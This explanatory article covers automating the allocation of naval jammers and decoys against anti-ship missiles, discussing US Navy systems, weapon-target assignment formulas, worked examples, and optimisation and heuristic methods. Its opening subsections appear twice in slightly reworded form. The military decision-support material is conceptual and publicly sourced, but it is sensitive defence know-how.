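# Automated allocation of electronic countermeasures: how to judge whether to delegate it

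## Electronic countermeasures and who allocates them

Electronic warfare (EW) is the military use of radio, radar and infrared energy to sense, deceive or disrupt an opponent, and protection against an opponent doing the same. The term in recent doctrine is "electromagnetic warfare", also abbreviated EW. EW has three parts. In electronic support, receivers pick up radar and radio signals, and software or an operator works out what sent them and from which direction. Electronic attack uses energy against the opponent's sensors, weapons and radios. Electronic protection keeps a force's own radars and radios working while the opponent tries to jam them. A ship under missile attack depends on electronic support to learn what is coming and on electronic attack to make it miss.

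A countermeasure is a jammer or decoy that makes an incoming weapon or hostile sensor fail. A jammer transmits energy that blinds or misleads the sensor, and a decoy gives the sensor something else to follow. Either can be onboard, meaning fixed to the ship or aircraft it protects, or offboard. Nulka, an offboard decoy that the United States and Australia developed together, is a hovering rocket that looks like a ship to a missile's radar. The AN/ALQ-248 is an offboard jamming pod carried by a US Navy helicopter. The choice matters because a crew can switch off an onboard jammer and reuse it a minute later, while a launched decoy can't be reused and the ship carries only so many.

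Jammers and decoys are called soft kill because they defeat a threat by deceiving or disrupting it, while hard kill means destroying it with a missile or gun. US destroyers carry both. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a fiscal 2025 report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists Standard Missiles, Evolved Sea Sparrow Missiles, a five-inch gun and the Phalanx close-in gun in the same combat system as the ship's EW suite. The usual argument for soft kill is that a ship defending itself with missiles eventually runs out of them, which doesn't happen with a jammer. Mike Meaney, a vice president at Northrop Grumman, made this argument in *Electronic Attack is Back* (2023), an article in the EW trade magazine JED. His company makes the jammer, so he has an interest in the argument, but a ship does carry a limited number of missiles.

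The success of soft kill is hard to confirm quickly, a drawback that gets less attention in sales material. Radar shows when a gun has destroyed a missile, but a missile fooled by a jammer keeps flying, and for some seconds it may look much like one that has not been fooled. So the crew has to judge whether to fire an interceptor at it as well.

Countermeasures need allocating only when there is more than one threat or countermeasure. For example, with five threats, two kinds of decoy, a jammer and a helicopter some distance away, somebody has to decide what to use against each threat and when. The software that does this is the allocator.

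### One missile, from detection to assessment

Take a single ship and a single radar-guided anti-ship missile flying low over the water.

The ship first detects the missile, either with its own radar or when its EW receiver picks up the missile's radar. People make no decisions at this point, having already chosen which sensors to run and how readily the system should raise an alarm.

To identify the signal, software then compares it with a threat library, a store of known enemy signals. It also tries to match the signal to a track on the ship's radar, so that the crew doesn't count one missile as two. An EW operator watching the display can accept or dispute the result. Mistakes here affect every later step, because a countermeasure chosen for the wrong missile may be useless.

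Someone then has to choose a jammer, decoy, interceptor, or some combination, and decide when to use it. Traditionally the operator proposes a response and an officer orders it. On a US warship that officer is usually the tactical action officer, whom the captain has authorized to direct the ship in combat. If other ships or aircraft are to help, someone also has to agree on the response with them, which for a long time meant talking over the radio.

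Using the countermeasure is mostly mechanical. The launcher fires, or the jammer transmits a response that engineers ashore wrote months or years before. The crew or software then assesses whether the missile is turning away and, if there is time for a second choice, uses the result to make it.

The crew may not have time to choose a countermeasure. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a low missile stays hidden below the horizon until it is close. In an invented example, a ship detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. It will arrive in 80 seconds. If identification takes 8 seconds and the countermeasure must be working 10 seconds before impact to have any effect, the crew has 62 seconds to choose. If the missile flies at 800 metres per second and everything else stays the same, it arrives in 30 seconds and the crew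 has 12 seconds to choose. If four of these faster missiles arrive together and one officer handles them in turn, the officer has 3 seconds for each, with no time left for assessment or a second try.

Better software can shorten the 8 seconds but can't do much about the 24 kilometres, whereas a sensor or decoy farther out can. The Navy wants a long-endurance decoy, still in development, partly to "stretch engagement timelines", as quoted in Naval News' *US Navy works to strengthen ‘non-kinetic’ shield*. Automation is therefore only one way for a navy to gain time.

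### Threat libraries and cognitive EW

In this sequence, the threat library identifies the threat and supplies a response prepared in advance. Both functions require that somebody has seen the signal before.

Casterline, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management*, explain why that assumption is weakening. Older radars were fixed analogue machines whose behaviour was stable, so analysts had time to capture a new signal and add it to the library. Modern radars are programmable and can change their behaviour from one moment to the next. Researchers have therefore pursued cognitive EW, in which systems choose, and sometimes learn, responses to signals that are not in the library.

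Their own work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory covers an early piece of this, recognising a signal's modulation, the way the sender varies the wave. An ordinary neural-network classifier can only answer with one of the labels it had in training. Shown something new, it will pick the nearest old label. So the laboratory's team trained a network to place signals in an abstract space instead, where distance stands for difference. Training uses three signals at a time: an anchor *a*, a signal *p* of the same type, and a signal *n* of a different type. With *d* for the distance between two signals and α for a chosen margin, the quantity to minimise is

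max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0 ).

The triplet loss reaches zero once the unlike signal is farther from the anchor than the like one by at least α. In an invented example with α = 1, d(a, p) = 2 and d(a, n) = 2.5, the loss is 0.5 and training moves the points; at d(a, n) = 3, the loss is zero and training stops moving them. Signals of the same type end up in clusters, so a signal far from every cluster may be a new type. Knowing that a signal is new is useful, but it is not enough to decide how to respond.

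Two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on choosing the response. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare dealt with communications signals, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures dealt with radars. Casterline and colleagues call both successful but give no further detail.

Discussions of delegation tend to confuse the speed of adapting a jamming response with the speed of allocating countermeasures. Casterline and colleagues say that adapting to an agile radar takes milliseconds or microseconds, which is too fast for a person to take part. Deciding which countermeasure goes to which missile takes seconds, so a person might still contribute. Casterline and colleagues argue that here, too, the number of adaptable targets is outgrowing what operators can manage. That's plausible, but it is the judgement of engineers who build such systems, and the need to automate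 jamming responses doesn't prove it or commit anyone to automating allocation.

A drawback of cognitive EW is that testers can't try out a response the system works out at sea before the ship sails, as they can with a prepared response and its intended signal. An allocator can be highly automated and still draw only on a library of prepared responses, so I expect most buyers would do better to ask separately how automated a product is and whether it can work out new responses than to ask whether it "has AI".

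## Electronic countermeasures and who allocates them

Electronic warfare (EW) is the military use of radio, radar and infrared energy to sense, deceive or disrupt an opponent, together with protection against an opponent who does the same. Recent doctrine uses the term "electromagnetic warfare" but keeps the abbreviation. The field has three parts. In electronic support, receivers pick up radar and radio signals, and software or an operator works out what sent them and from which direction. Electronic attack directs energy at the opponent's sensors, weapons and radios. Electronic protection keeps a force's own radars and radios working while the opponent tries to jam them. A ship under missile attack depends on electronic support to identify the incoming missile and on electronic attack to make it miss.

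A countermeasure is a jammer or decoy that makes an incoming weapon or hostile sensor fail. A jammer transmits energy that blinds or misleads the sensor, and a decoy gives the sensor something else to follow. Either can be onboard, meaning fixed to the ship or aircraft it protects, or offboard. Nulka, a decoy that the United States and Australia developed together, is a hovering rocket that looks like a ship to a missile's radar. The AN/ALQ-248 is an offboard jammer, a pod carried by US Navy helicopters. The choice of countermeasure depends partly on supply, because a crew can switch an onboard jammer off and reuse it a minute later, but a launched decoy can be used only once and the ship carries a limited number.

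Jammers and decoys are soft kill, which means they defeat a threat by deceiving or disrupting it. Hard kill means destroying it with a missile or gun. A US destroyer has both. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a fiscal 2025 report on the Aegis combat system by the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists Standard Missiles, Evolved Sea Sparrow Missiles, a five-inch gun and the Phalanx close-in gun alongside the ship's electronic warfare (EW) suite. The usual argument for soft kill is that a ship that shoots missiles at missiles eventually runs out of them, while a jammer doesn't run out. Mike Meaney, a vice president at Northrop Grumman, made this argument in *Electronic Attack is Back* (2023), an article in the EW trade magazine JED. His company sells jammers, but he is right that a ship can run out of missiles.

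Soft kill is hard to confirm, a drawback that gets less attention in sales material. Radar shows when a gun has destroyed a missile, but a missile fooled by a jammer keeps flying, and for some seconds it may look much like one that has not been fooled. The crew therefore has to judge whether to fire an interceptor at it as well.

Defending against five threats with two kinds of decoy, a jammer and a helicopter some distance away requires deciding which countermeasure to use against each threat, and when. The allocator is the software that does this.

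### One missile, from detection to assessment

Take a single ship and a single radar-guided anti-ship missile flying low over the water.

The ship first detects the missile, either with its own radar or when its EW receiver picks up the missile's radar. People chose beforehand which sensors to run and how readily the system should raise an alarm, and they decide nothing at the moment of detection.

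Software then tries to identify the signal by comparing it with a threat library, a store of known enemy signals. It also tries to match the signal to a track on the ship's radar, so that the crew doesn't count one missile as two. An EW operator watching the display can accept or dispute the result. A mistake here affects every later step, since the best countermeasure for the wrong missile may not work against the real one.

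Someone then has to choose whether to use a jammer, a decoy, an interceptor or some combination, and when. Traditionally the operator proposes a response and an officer orders it. On a US warship that officer is usually the tactical action officer, whom the captain has authorized to fight the ship. If other ships or aircraft are to help, someone also has to agree the plan with them, which for a long time was done by talking over the radio.

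Using the countermeasure is mostly mechanical. The launcher fires, or the jammer transmits a response that engineers ashore wrote months or years before. The crew or software then assesses whether the missile is turning away, and uses the result to choose again if there is time.

A ship's crew may not have time to choose a countermeasure against a low-flying missile. Radar travels in nearly straight lines, so the missile stays hidden below the horizon until it is close. In an invented example, a ship detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. It will arrive in 80 seconds. If identification takes 8 seconds and the countermeasure must be working 10 seconds before impact to have any effect, the crew has 62 seconds to choose. If the missile instead flies at 800 metres per second, it arrives in 30 seconds and the crew has 12 seconds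 to choose. If four of these faster missiles arrive together and one officer handles them in turn, the officer has 3 seconds for each and no time for a second try.

Automation is only one way for a navy to gain time. Better software can shorten the 8 seconds but can't do much about the 24 kilometres, while a sensor or decoy farther out can. The Navy wants a long-endurance decoy, still in development, partly for its ability to "stretch engagement timelines", as quoted in Naval News' *US Navy works to strengthen ‘non-kinetic’ shield*.

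### Threat libraries and cognitive EW

In this sequence, the threat library identifies the threat and supplies the response. Both functions require that somebody has encountered the signal before.

*Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management* (Casterline, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) explains why that assumption is weakening. Older radars were fixed analogue machines whose behaviour was stable, so analysts had time to capture and characterise a new signal. Modern radars are programmable and can change their behaviour quickly. Researchers have responded with cognitive EW systems, which choose, and sometimes learn, responses to signals that are not in the library.

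Their own work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory covers an early piece of this, recognising a signal's modulation, the way the sender varies the wave. An ordinary neural-network classifier can only answer with one of the labels it had in training, so it forces anything new under an old label. The laboratory's team instead trained a network to place signals in an abstract space where distance stands for difference. Training uses three signals at a time: an anchor *a*, a signal *p* of the same type, and a signal *n* of a different type. With *d* for the distance between two signals and α for a chosen margin, the quantity to minimise is

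max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0 ).

The loss reaches zero once the unlike signal is farther from the anchor than the like one by at least α. Suppose α = 1 and d(a, p) = 2. If d(a, n) = 2.5, the loss is 0.5 and training moves the points; if d(a, n) = 3, the loss is zero and training leaves them alone. Signals of the same type end up in clusters, and a signal far from every cluster may be a new type. Detecting new signals is useful, but it does not determine how to respond to them.

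Two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to automate the response itself. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare dealt with communications signals, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures dealt with radars. Casterline and colleagues call both successful but don't elaborate.

Discussions of this subject tend to confuse the speed of adapting a signal with the speed of allocating countermeasures. Casterline and colleagues say that adapting a response to an agile radar takes milliseconds or microseconds, which is too fast for a person to take part. Deciding which countermeasure goes to which missile takes seconds, so a person might still contribute. Casterline and colleagues argue that the number of adaptable targets is outgrowing what operators can manage here too. That's plausible, but it is the judgement of engineers who build such systems, and the need to automate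 signal adaptation doesn't prove that allocation must be automated as well.

Cognitive EW also has a drawback. A prepared response can be tested against its intended signal before the ship sails, but a response that the system works out at sea is used without that testing. An allocator can be highly automated while drawing only on a library of prepared responses, so a buyer learns more by asking separately how automated a product is and whether it can devise new responses than by asking whether it "has AI".

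### Degrees of delegation

The easiest way to tell the degrees apart is to ask what happens if the crew does nothing.

- **Decision support:** nothing happens. The software recommends an action, and a person must still order it.
- **Operator-supervised action:** the countermeasure goes. The system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Full delegation:** the countermeasure goes, and nobody has a chance to stop it.

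Delegation here covers both operator-supervised action and full delegation, because in both the allocator's choice takes effect without an order. These categories are less distinct in practice. An officer with three seconds to veto a launch is nominally a supervisor, but whether crews can supervise at that speed has to be tested by experiment. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it has also delegated the decision, even if the procedure is not officially called delegation.

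The level of automation can vary within a single ship. A captain could let the system jam by itself, because the crew can stop the jamming, but still insist on ordering each decoy. Identification might be automatic while the choice of countermeasure is not. A description of a system as "automatic" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which steps, threats and countermeasures it covers.

### Two US Navy systems

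The Soft Kill Coordination System (SKCS) is the closest publicly documented example of a fielded allocator. It is government-developed software for the AN/SLQ-32, the EW suite on most large US surface warships, and it directs and schedules both onboard and offboard jammers and decoys. When the helicopter pod works with the ship, the ship's receiver detects the missile, and SKCS then cues and controls the pod over a data link. The fullest description is in the US Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), where the Navy says the software will match EW tracks to radar tracks and support "automatic and semi-automatic engagements" with Nulka, the onboard jammer and offboard systems. The Navy doesn't define those two terms in the document, so they may not correspond to full delegation and decision support. The same budget paid for moving a set of algorithms called Softkill Performance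 and Real-Time Assessment (SPARTA) into SKCS. SPARTA addresses the drawback of soft kill described above. It measures features of the engagement as it unfolds and estimates whether the countermeasure is working, which helps the crew decide how to divide threats between soft and hard kill and when to save a missile. JED described it in 2023 as part of SKCS. There is no public figure for how often its estimates are right, which matters because a false report that a countermeasure is working could persuade a crew to hold back the interceptor that would have saved the ship.

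Electronic Warfare Battle Management for Surface Defense, an Office of Naval Research project, aimed to help several ships and aircraft defend together. Sailors demonstrated it at sea in July 2014, during a large international exercise, according to a Navy announcement republished by Innovation Toronto (2014). Crews shared information about hostile radars and sensors over existing data networks, and optimisation software helped them coordinate countermeasures across platforms, which they had normally done by voice radio. David Tremper, the programme officer, said it would let crews make "more informed decisions", which describes decision support. The office claimed gains in speed and precision. An improvement over voice radio is easy to believe, but a sponsor's account of a demonstration can't establish how the software's choices compare with those of a good crew.

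### The position in late 2026

SKCS is at sea in some versions of SEWIP Block 2, the current receiver upgrade to the AN/SLQ-32, including the one on Aegis destroyers. Block 3 adds a powerful new jammer to that receiver. JED's *Northrop Grumman Contracted for Additional SEWIP Block 3 Buy* (2026), on a $334.4 million production contract, still lists the soft-kill coordinator as part of the programme. Taylor (2026), in *Electronic warfare systems to be supplied for U.S. Navy ships*, reported that by the end of March Northrop Grumman was under contract for as many as 24 Block 3 systems, including the first for an aircraft carrier. USS Pinckney received the first Block 3 system in 2023. Seapower's *Navy Completes USS Chung-Hoon, James E. Williams Modernizations* (2026) reports that those two destroyers have since completed their refits. Shephard Media's *US Navy eyes SEWIP Block 3 for carriers*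 reports that the Navy also plans to fit Block 3 to its Nimitz-class carriers.

Pinckney went to war against Iran in March 2026. Naval News' *US Navy’s First MOD 2 DDG Makes Combat Debut in Epic Fury* describes the ship launching Tomahawk cruise missiles at land targets, which is not evidence of how its jammer or SKCS performs against an incoming missile.

The test record is thinner than the deployment record. DOT&E's *Surface Electronic Warfare Improvement Program (SEWIP) Block 2*, covering fiscal 2024, reports that there was too little data to judge whether the system was effective. Follow-on testing, which includes how well SKCS works with decoys and the Aegis combat system, was running three years late for lack of ships and test resources. The Navy could not test against several of the more demanding threats because it had not paid to program them into the test equipment. It expected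 to finish testing in fiscal 2025, with the results going into a classified report. The helicopter pod's initial operational test has also slipped, from fiscal 2022 in the Navy's 2019 budget to fiscal 2026 in the plan as of early 2024.

Britain has published less. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's Project DEEP THOUGHT applies AI to electronic warfare data to support "operational understanding and decision-making", as worded in UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare*. He presented it among decision-support tools for commanders. That account doesn't describe the software choosing jammers or decoys, and the project seems to belong to the sensing side of EW. Drone Wars UK's *UK military AI programmes* (2026), a campaign group's running list, records that the Ministry of Defence named the programme only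 after refusing to do so, and that little else is known. The list also includes a system closer to an allocator, the Royal Navy's SyCOIEA, a research demonstrator that helps operators evaluate threats and assign weapons under pressure. It appears to be in use on some Type 45 destroyers. More detail is unlikely to come soon. Asked about another AI project, Pollard (2026), in *Electronic Warfare*, replied that the ministry does not routinely comment on the development, deployment or performance of such work.

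Manufacturers say more publicly but give less detail. Lockheed Martin's *Navigating the Next Wave* (2026) advertises "AI-enabled advanced, distributed, and cooperative EW systems" without naming one or explaining what the AI does or how it was tested. It also says that the AN/SLQ-32(V)6, the Block 2 receiver, has proved effective in real-world use. The most recent public finding on that equipment from the Pentagon's own testers was "insufficient data", though the company's claim may be true, since crews have used the receiver for years and the classified results may be good. The Navy's description of SKCS covers scheduling, track matching and assessment algorithms, none of which requires machine learning. Based on the public record, the software that allocates countermeasures on American destroyers is fairly conventional automation, and "AI jammer" is mostly a marketing term.

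## Stating the allocation problem and solving it

Before software can allocate countermeasures, somebody has to express "defend the ship" as a quantity to maximize or minimize. Operations researchers usually start from a formula that Manne published in 1958 for assigning weapons to targets. Arslan's doctoral thesis, *Weapon-Target Assignment for Air Defense of Naval Forces* (2024), reviews dozens of later formulas based on it.

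Number the threats j and the countermeasures i. The allocator chooses xᵢⱼ, the number of times to use countermeasure i against threat j, so as to minimise

Σⱼ vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

while keeping Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ nᵢ for every countermeasure i. Each xᵢⱼ must be a whole number. Σⱼ means "add up over the threats" and Πᵢ means "multiply over the countermeasures". The other symbols are inputs, and each has a different origin.

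- The list of threats j comes from the ship's sensors and the software that matches their reports. If that software counts one missile as two, the allocator spends a countermeasure on a missile that doesn't exist.
- vⱼ is the value at risk, meaning the loss if threat j gets through. People set it, usually long before the engagement.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one use of countermeasure i defeats threat j. The full grid of these numbers is the effectiveness table. Engineers estimate it from trials, simulations and intelligence about the enemy weapon.
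- nᵢ is the stock of countermeasure i, the one input that a crew can check by counting.

If one use of a countermeasure fails with probability 1 − pᵢⱼ, then xᵢⱼ uses all fail with probability (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ. Multiplying these probabilities over the countermeasures gives the chance that the threat gets past all of them. Multiplying that chance by vⱼ gives the expected loss from the threat, and summing over the threats gives the expected loss for the whole raid. This sum is the objective function, which the allocator tries to minimize.

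The values and the effectiveness table depend heavily on judgement, even though they look like data. Laird (2016), in *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives each threat a damage level from 0 to 3, cubes it, and multiplies the result by ten and by the chance of a hit. With equal chances of a hit, a level 3 threat therefore counts 27 times as much as a level 1 threat, whereas squaring the level would make it count 9 times as much. His probabilities of success come from a formula that depends only on the target's distance, and they always fall between 0.78 and 1. Laird says that such inputs are notional and that real data should replace them, but an operator looking at the recommendation on a screen could not tell that the inputs were notional.

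### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Three missiles, A, B and C, are approaching a ship that can use its jammer J and its decoy D once each.

| Threat | Value at risk | J works with probability | D works with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With no defence the expected loss is 22. A natural method is the greedy one, which takes the most valuable action first and then the best of what remains. J on A saves 10 × 0.9 = 9, more than any other action, so J goes to A. The best remaining use of D is on B, where it saves 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, bringing the total saved to 11.4.

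There are only nine plans that use both countermeasures, so a person can check them all. Each cell gives the expected value saved.

| | D on A | D on B | D on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| J on A | 9.8 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| J on B | 14.4 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| J on C | 10.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The best plan puts D on A and J on B and saves 14.4. D is nearly as good as J against A, but only J is much use against B. Moving J from A to B loses 1 on A and gains 4 on B. The greedy method doesn't find this plan because it assigns J before accounting for what D can do.

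This is the argument vendors make for optimisation, but it depends heavily on p, the true probability that D works on A. The "optimal" plan saves 10p + 6.4 and the greedy plan saves 11.4 whatever p is, so they are equal at p = 0.5. If the table gives 0.8 but p is 0.4, the optimal plan saves 1 point less than the greedy plan, and the software will still recommend it without warning.

The values matter in the same way. If B's value is set at 2 instead of 8, the best plan becomes J on A and D on C, which saves 11 and leaves B unopposed. The best plan ignores B whenever its value is below 3.75. This isn't a malfunction, because with two countermeasures and three missiles, every plan in the table leaves some missile unopposed. But if B is heading for a different ship from A, whoever set the value has decided, perhaps unknowingly, which crew goes undefended.

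### What soft kill changes

The formula fits guns and interceptors best, because each shot goes at one target. Jammers and decoys fit it less well.

A decoy can divert several missiles at once. Suppose one launch of D could work on both A and C, with the probabilities in the table. Using D against A and C, and J against B, would then save 8 + 2 + 6.4 = 16.4. The formula can't describe that plan because it counts D against A and D against C as two uses of D. This can be fixed by choosing a set of launches S instead of a list of pairs, and minimising Σⱼ vⱼ Lⱼ(S), where Lⱼ(S) is the probability that threat j gets through given everything in S. This describes the problem better, but it requires an estimate of Lⱼ for every combination of launches. Ten possible launches give 1,024 combinations for each type of threat.

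Effects also depend on timing and position. A decoy that works at one moment on one side of the ship may do nothing ten seconds later on the other side. The invented table above has six probabilities. Allowing for ten launch times and eight directions would raise that to 480, and few navies could afford enough trials to measure them all. Arslan's version of the problem, for naval air defence, accounts for some of this by including the ship's own turns, the sectors where a weapon or sensor can't point, and the time needed to switch targets. It is also much harder to solve.

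The formula multiplies the chances of failure, which is correct only if the countermeasures work independently. For J and D together on A, it gives a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. But Benaskeur, Bossé and Blodgett (2007), in *Combat resource allocation planning in naval engagements*, a Canadian defence research report, say that jamming and decoys must act together and complement each other. If so, the joint probability can't be calculated from trials of each device alone.

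The most serious problem is that a decoy that draws off one missile can send another into the ship, which no version of the original formula can represent. Every factor (1 − pᵢⱼ) lies between 0 and 1, so adding a countermeasure can never raise the expected loss. An allocator built on the formula will therefore treat a spare decoy as harmless. Suppose the example also includes a fourth missile, E, with a value of 10, that would miss if left alone, and that launching D where it works against A has a probability h of bringing E onto the ship. The plan that saved 14.4 now saves 14.4 − 10h. If D's position against B carries no such risk, the greedy plan becomes the better one once h passes 0.3. Real cases of diverted missiles belong under the check on harm to friendly forces. An allocator for soft kill needs a term for harm, and a reviewer can check for one by asking for the objective function.

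The formula also includes no penalty for using up the last decoy. If a second raid may follow, someone has to add a penalty for each launch, and its size is another judgement. A jammer needs no such penalty, but it can counter only a limited number of missiles at once, so its limit applies at each moment rather than to the whole engagement.

### Choosing the objective

According to Arslan's review, minimising expected loss is the most common goal across the field, but work on naval task groups has generally maximised the probability that no missile gets through. Other authors have minimised the cost of firing or the disruption to a schedule already under way. The best action can depend on the goal, even with the same data.

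*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how far the best rule depends on the goal. In its model, a commander has a fixed number of interceptors to fire in each round and learns after each round which threats survive. The paper compares three goals: clearing all threats in the shortest expected time, maximising the chance of clearing them all by a deadline, and maximising the number of useful shots, meaning those not fired at a threat that other shots have already stopped.

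One of their examples has two threats and four interceptors per round. A single interceptor fails against the harder threat with probability 0.7 and against the easier one with probability 0.4. A greedy rule for useful shots sends three interceptors at the harder threat and one at the easier, while an even split sends two at each. In the first round, the three-and-one split averages 3.19 useful shots and the even split 3.10. But the even split is more likely to stop both threats in that round, with probability 0.43 against 0.39, and it is slightly faster over the whole engagement, at about 1.76 rounds against 1.79. Although the differences are small, a ship that must survive this raid should, strictly, split its interceptors differently from one that must save missiles for the next.

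Chen and colleagues also prove that spreading fire evenly is optimal for all three goals when the threats are identical or the defender has at most two shots per round. Even spreading ignores the effectiveness table, so errors in the table don't affect it, but it can do much worse than the best allocation when some threats are very hard to stop and others very easy. In one of their cases, with three threats and three shots in each of three rounds, the best first round fires two shots at the hardest threat, one at the next and none at the easiest, which is left for later. A crew would therefore see the software hold fire at first on a missile it could probably stop.

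These results are for interceptors. They assume that shots are independent, that each shot engages one target, and that the defender can reliably see the outcome of each round. Often none of these assumptions holds for soft kill, so the proofs don't carry over to decoys, but the best allocation still depends on the goal.

A goal can also fail when there are more missiles than countermeasures. In the J and D example, the ship has two countermeasures against three missiles. Unless a decoy covers two missiles, every plan has zero chance of stopping all three, so an allocator that maximises that chance scores every plan the same and chooses by its tie-breaking rule. A buyer won't see this problem in demonstrations that have enough countermeasures for every missile.

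### Exact optimisation

Integer programming is the usual way to find the true optimum. It handles problems whose unknowns must be whole numbers, such as how many decoys to launch. Most solvers use some form of branch and bound. In the invented example, once the solver has found the plan that saves 14.4, it considers the branch in which J goes to C. J saves 2 there, and D can't save more than 8 anywhere, so no plan in that branch can save more than 10. The solver discards the branch without examining its individual plans. It keeps splitting and discarding branches until no remaining plan could beat the best one found.

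At that point the solver has proved that no other plan scores better on the formula. If it stops early, it can still report a bound, such as "this plan saves 14.4 and no plan can save more than 15". Few other methods can do that. The proof applies only to the model, so it remains valid even when the table is wrong.

Speed is harder to guarantee. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the assignment problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Looking several rounds ahead makes the problem harder. In the model of Chen and colleagues, ten threats can survive in 1,024 different combinations, and ten interceptors can be divided among ten threats in 92,378 ways. Arslan found that an exact model of naval air defence was too slow for real-time use. Approximating it with a simpler linear model helped, as did breaking it into stages, but neither helped enough, so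 Arslan turned to approximate methods.

Laird's thesis gives grounds for optimism about solving the allocation problem. His decision aid, Athena, pairs missiles and guns with air, surface and underwater targets. It first discards pairings ruled out by range, direction or target type. It then gives each remaining pairing a reward based on the target's danger, the chance of success and the urgency, and an integer program picks the set of pairings with the highest total. Each target gets at most one weapon, so the total is a plain sum that avoids the hard multiplication in Manne's formula. Athena also predicts where targets will be in two later periods. It halves the reward for acting in the first of these and cuts it to a third in the second.

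Laird's abstract gives a time of about two seconds for 4 weapon systems and 13 targets on an ordinary laptop, but the timing results show 3.04 seconds for that case. The two-second figure fits the smaller case of 2 weapon systems and 4 targets, which took 2.09 seconds. With 8 weapon systems and 150 targets, the time was 15.77 seconds. The optimisation hardly slowed down, taking 1.99 seconds in this largest case, while preparing the list of possible pairings took 13.28. That's encouraging, because Laird did the preparation in spreadsheet code, which a professional team could presumably make much faster. With a free solver instead of the commercial one, the 13-target case took 4.38 seconds.

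Assigning one of 4 weapon systems to each of 13 threats allows 4¹³ plans, about 67 million. Laird counts more than 600 billion and argues that people can't solve the allocation problem by hand. The larger figure matches the number of ways to pick any 13 of the 52 possible pairings of threat and weapon system, including picks that engage one threat twice and another not at all. Nobody could compare even 67 million plans, but experienced operators don't choose by listing plans, so neither number measures how well they choose.

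The study also leaves out jammers and decoys. Laird typed in all the data by hand, and the model assumes every engagement succeeds, so any target that survives has to be picked up in the next run. The study shows that the arithmetic can be fast enough in a simplified case, but it gives no evidence that the resulting plans defend a ship better.

### Fixed rules and heuristics

A fixed rule avoids the search. Benaskeur and colleagues used one to allocate soft kill in a simulated frigate. Their software ranked the threats by danger and gave each in turn a jamming channel and a decoy launcher until none remained. For missiles and guns, they compared three planners. The first was similarly simple and gave missiles only to the two most dangerous threats. The second built a tree of what to do if each shot hit or missed. The third improved that kind of plan by tabu search, which repeatedly makes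 a small change to the plan, accepts some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck, and keeps a list of recent plans to avoid returning to them.

The elaborate planners generally did better, but their performance fell faster as the number of missiles rose. Benaskeur and colleagues attribute this to planning time, because with many missiles the software could not finish a good plan before it had to act. Computers have improved greatly since 2007, so the number of missiles at which this happens must have changed. The pattern may well remain, since the number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of missiles.

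In the same simulations, soft kill worked better than hard kill in large raids and worse in small ones, and using both worked better than using either alone. Soft kill did better in large raids partly because the model assumed that the ship could deal with more missiles at once by soft kill than by hard kill, and placed almost no limits on the use of decoys.

A fixed rule guarantees speed and predictability. A tester can work out in advance what it will do in any situation, and a crew can learn it. Its quality is not guaranteed without a proof, such as the one Chen and colleagues gave for even spreading against identical threats. Benaskeur and colleagues noted that their simple planner worked very much like the Canadian navy's combat systems of the time, so comparing a new allocator with a simple rule often means comparing it with what a ship already has.

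Heuristics fall between rules and exact methods. They search for a good plan without proving that it is the best. Examples include greedy choice, tabu search and genetic algorithms. Genetic algorithms, which recombine good plans to make new ones, are popular in the papers that Arslan reviews. Most heuristics come with test results but no guarantee of how good the plan will be. However, a tabu search that keeps the best plan it finds never ends with a worse plan than it started with, by its own scoring.

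Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for the greedy rule, but only for one of two goals. If the goal is to make as many useful shots as possible, the rule always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63%, however many rounds there are. For two rounds the guarantee is 75%. If the goal is to clear every threat by a deadline, there is no such guarantee. Even with two rounds, they construct raids in which the greedy rule's chance of success, as a share of the best possible chance, shrinks towards zero as the raid grows. The rule uses extra shots to make sure of the easy threats in the first round and leaves too few for the hard ones. In their numerical tests greedy rules came close to the optimum across a range of raids, so the bad cases may be rare, but an enemy chooses the mix of missiles and has no reason to choose a typical one.

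### Bayesian and learning methods

The methods above take the effectiveness table as given, whereas a Bayesian method treats part of it as uncertain and updates it as evidence arrives. It assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses, then raises or lowers those probabilities according to how well each hypothesis predicted what the sensors received.

In the invented example, missile A could be one of two types. D works on type 1 with probability 0.8 and on type 2 with probability 0.3, while J works on either type with probability 0.9. The software initially gives type 1 a probability of 0.6, so D's overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. That is above the break-even point of 0.5, so the best plan is still D on A. Then the receiver picks up a signal that type 1 would produce with probability 0.2 and type 2 with probability 0.6. Bayes' theorem gives type 1 a new probability of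 (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6), which is one third. D's chance against A falls to 0.47, and the best plan switches to J on A and D on B. This switch is the right choice if the signal probabilities are accurate, but they come from a table of estimates.

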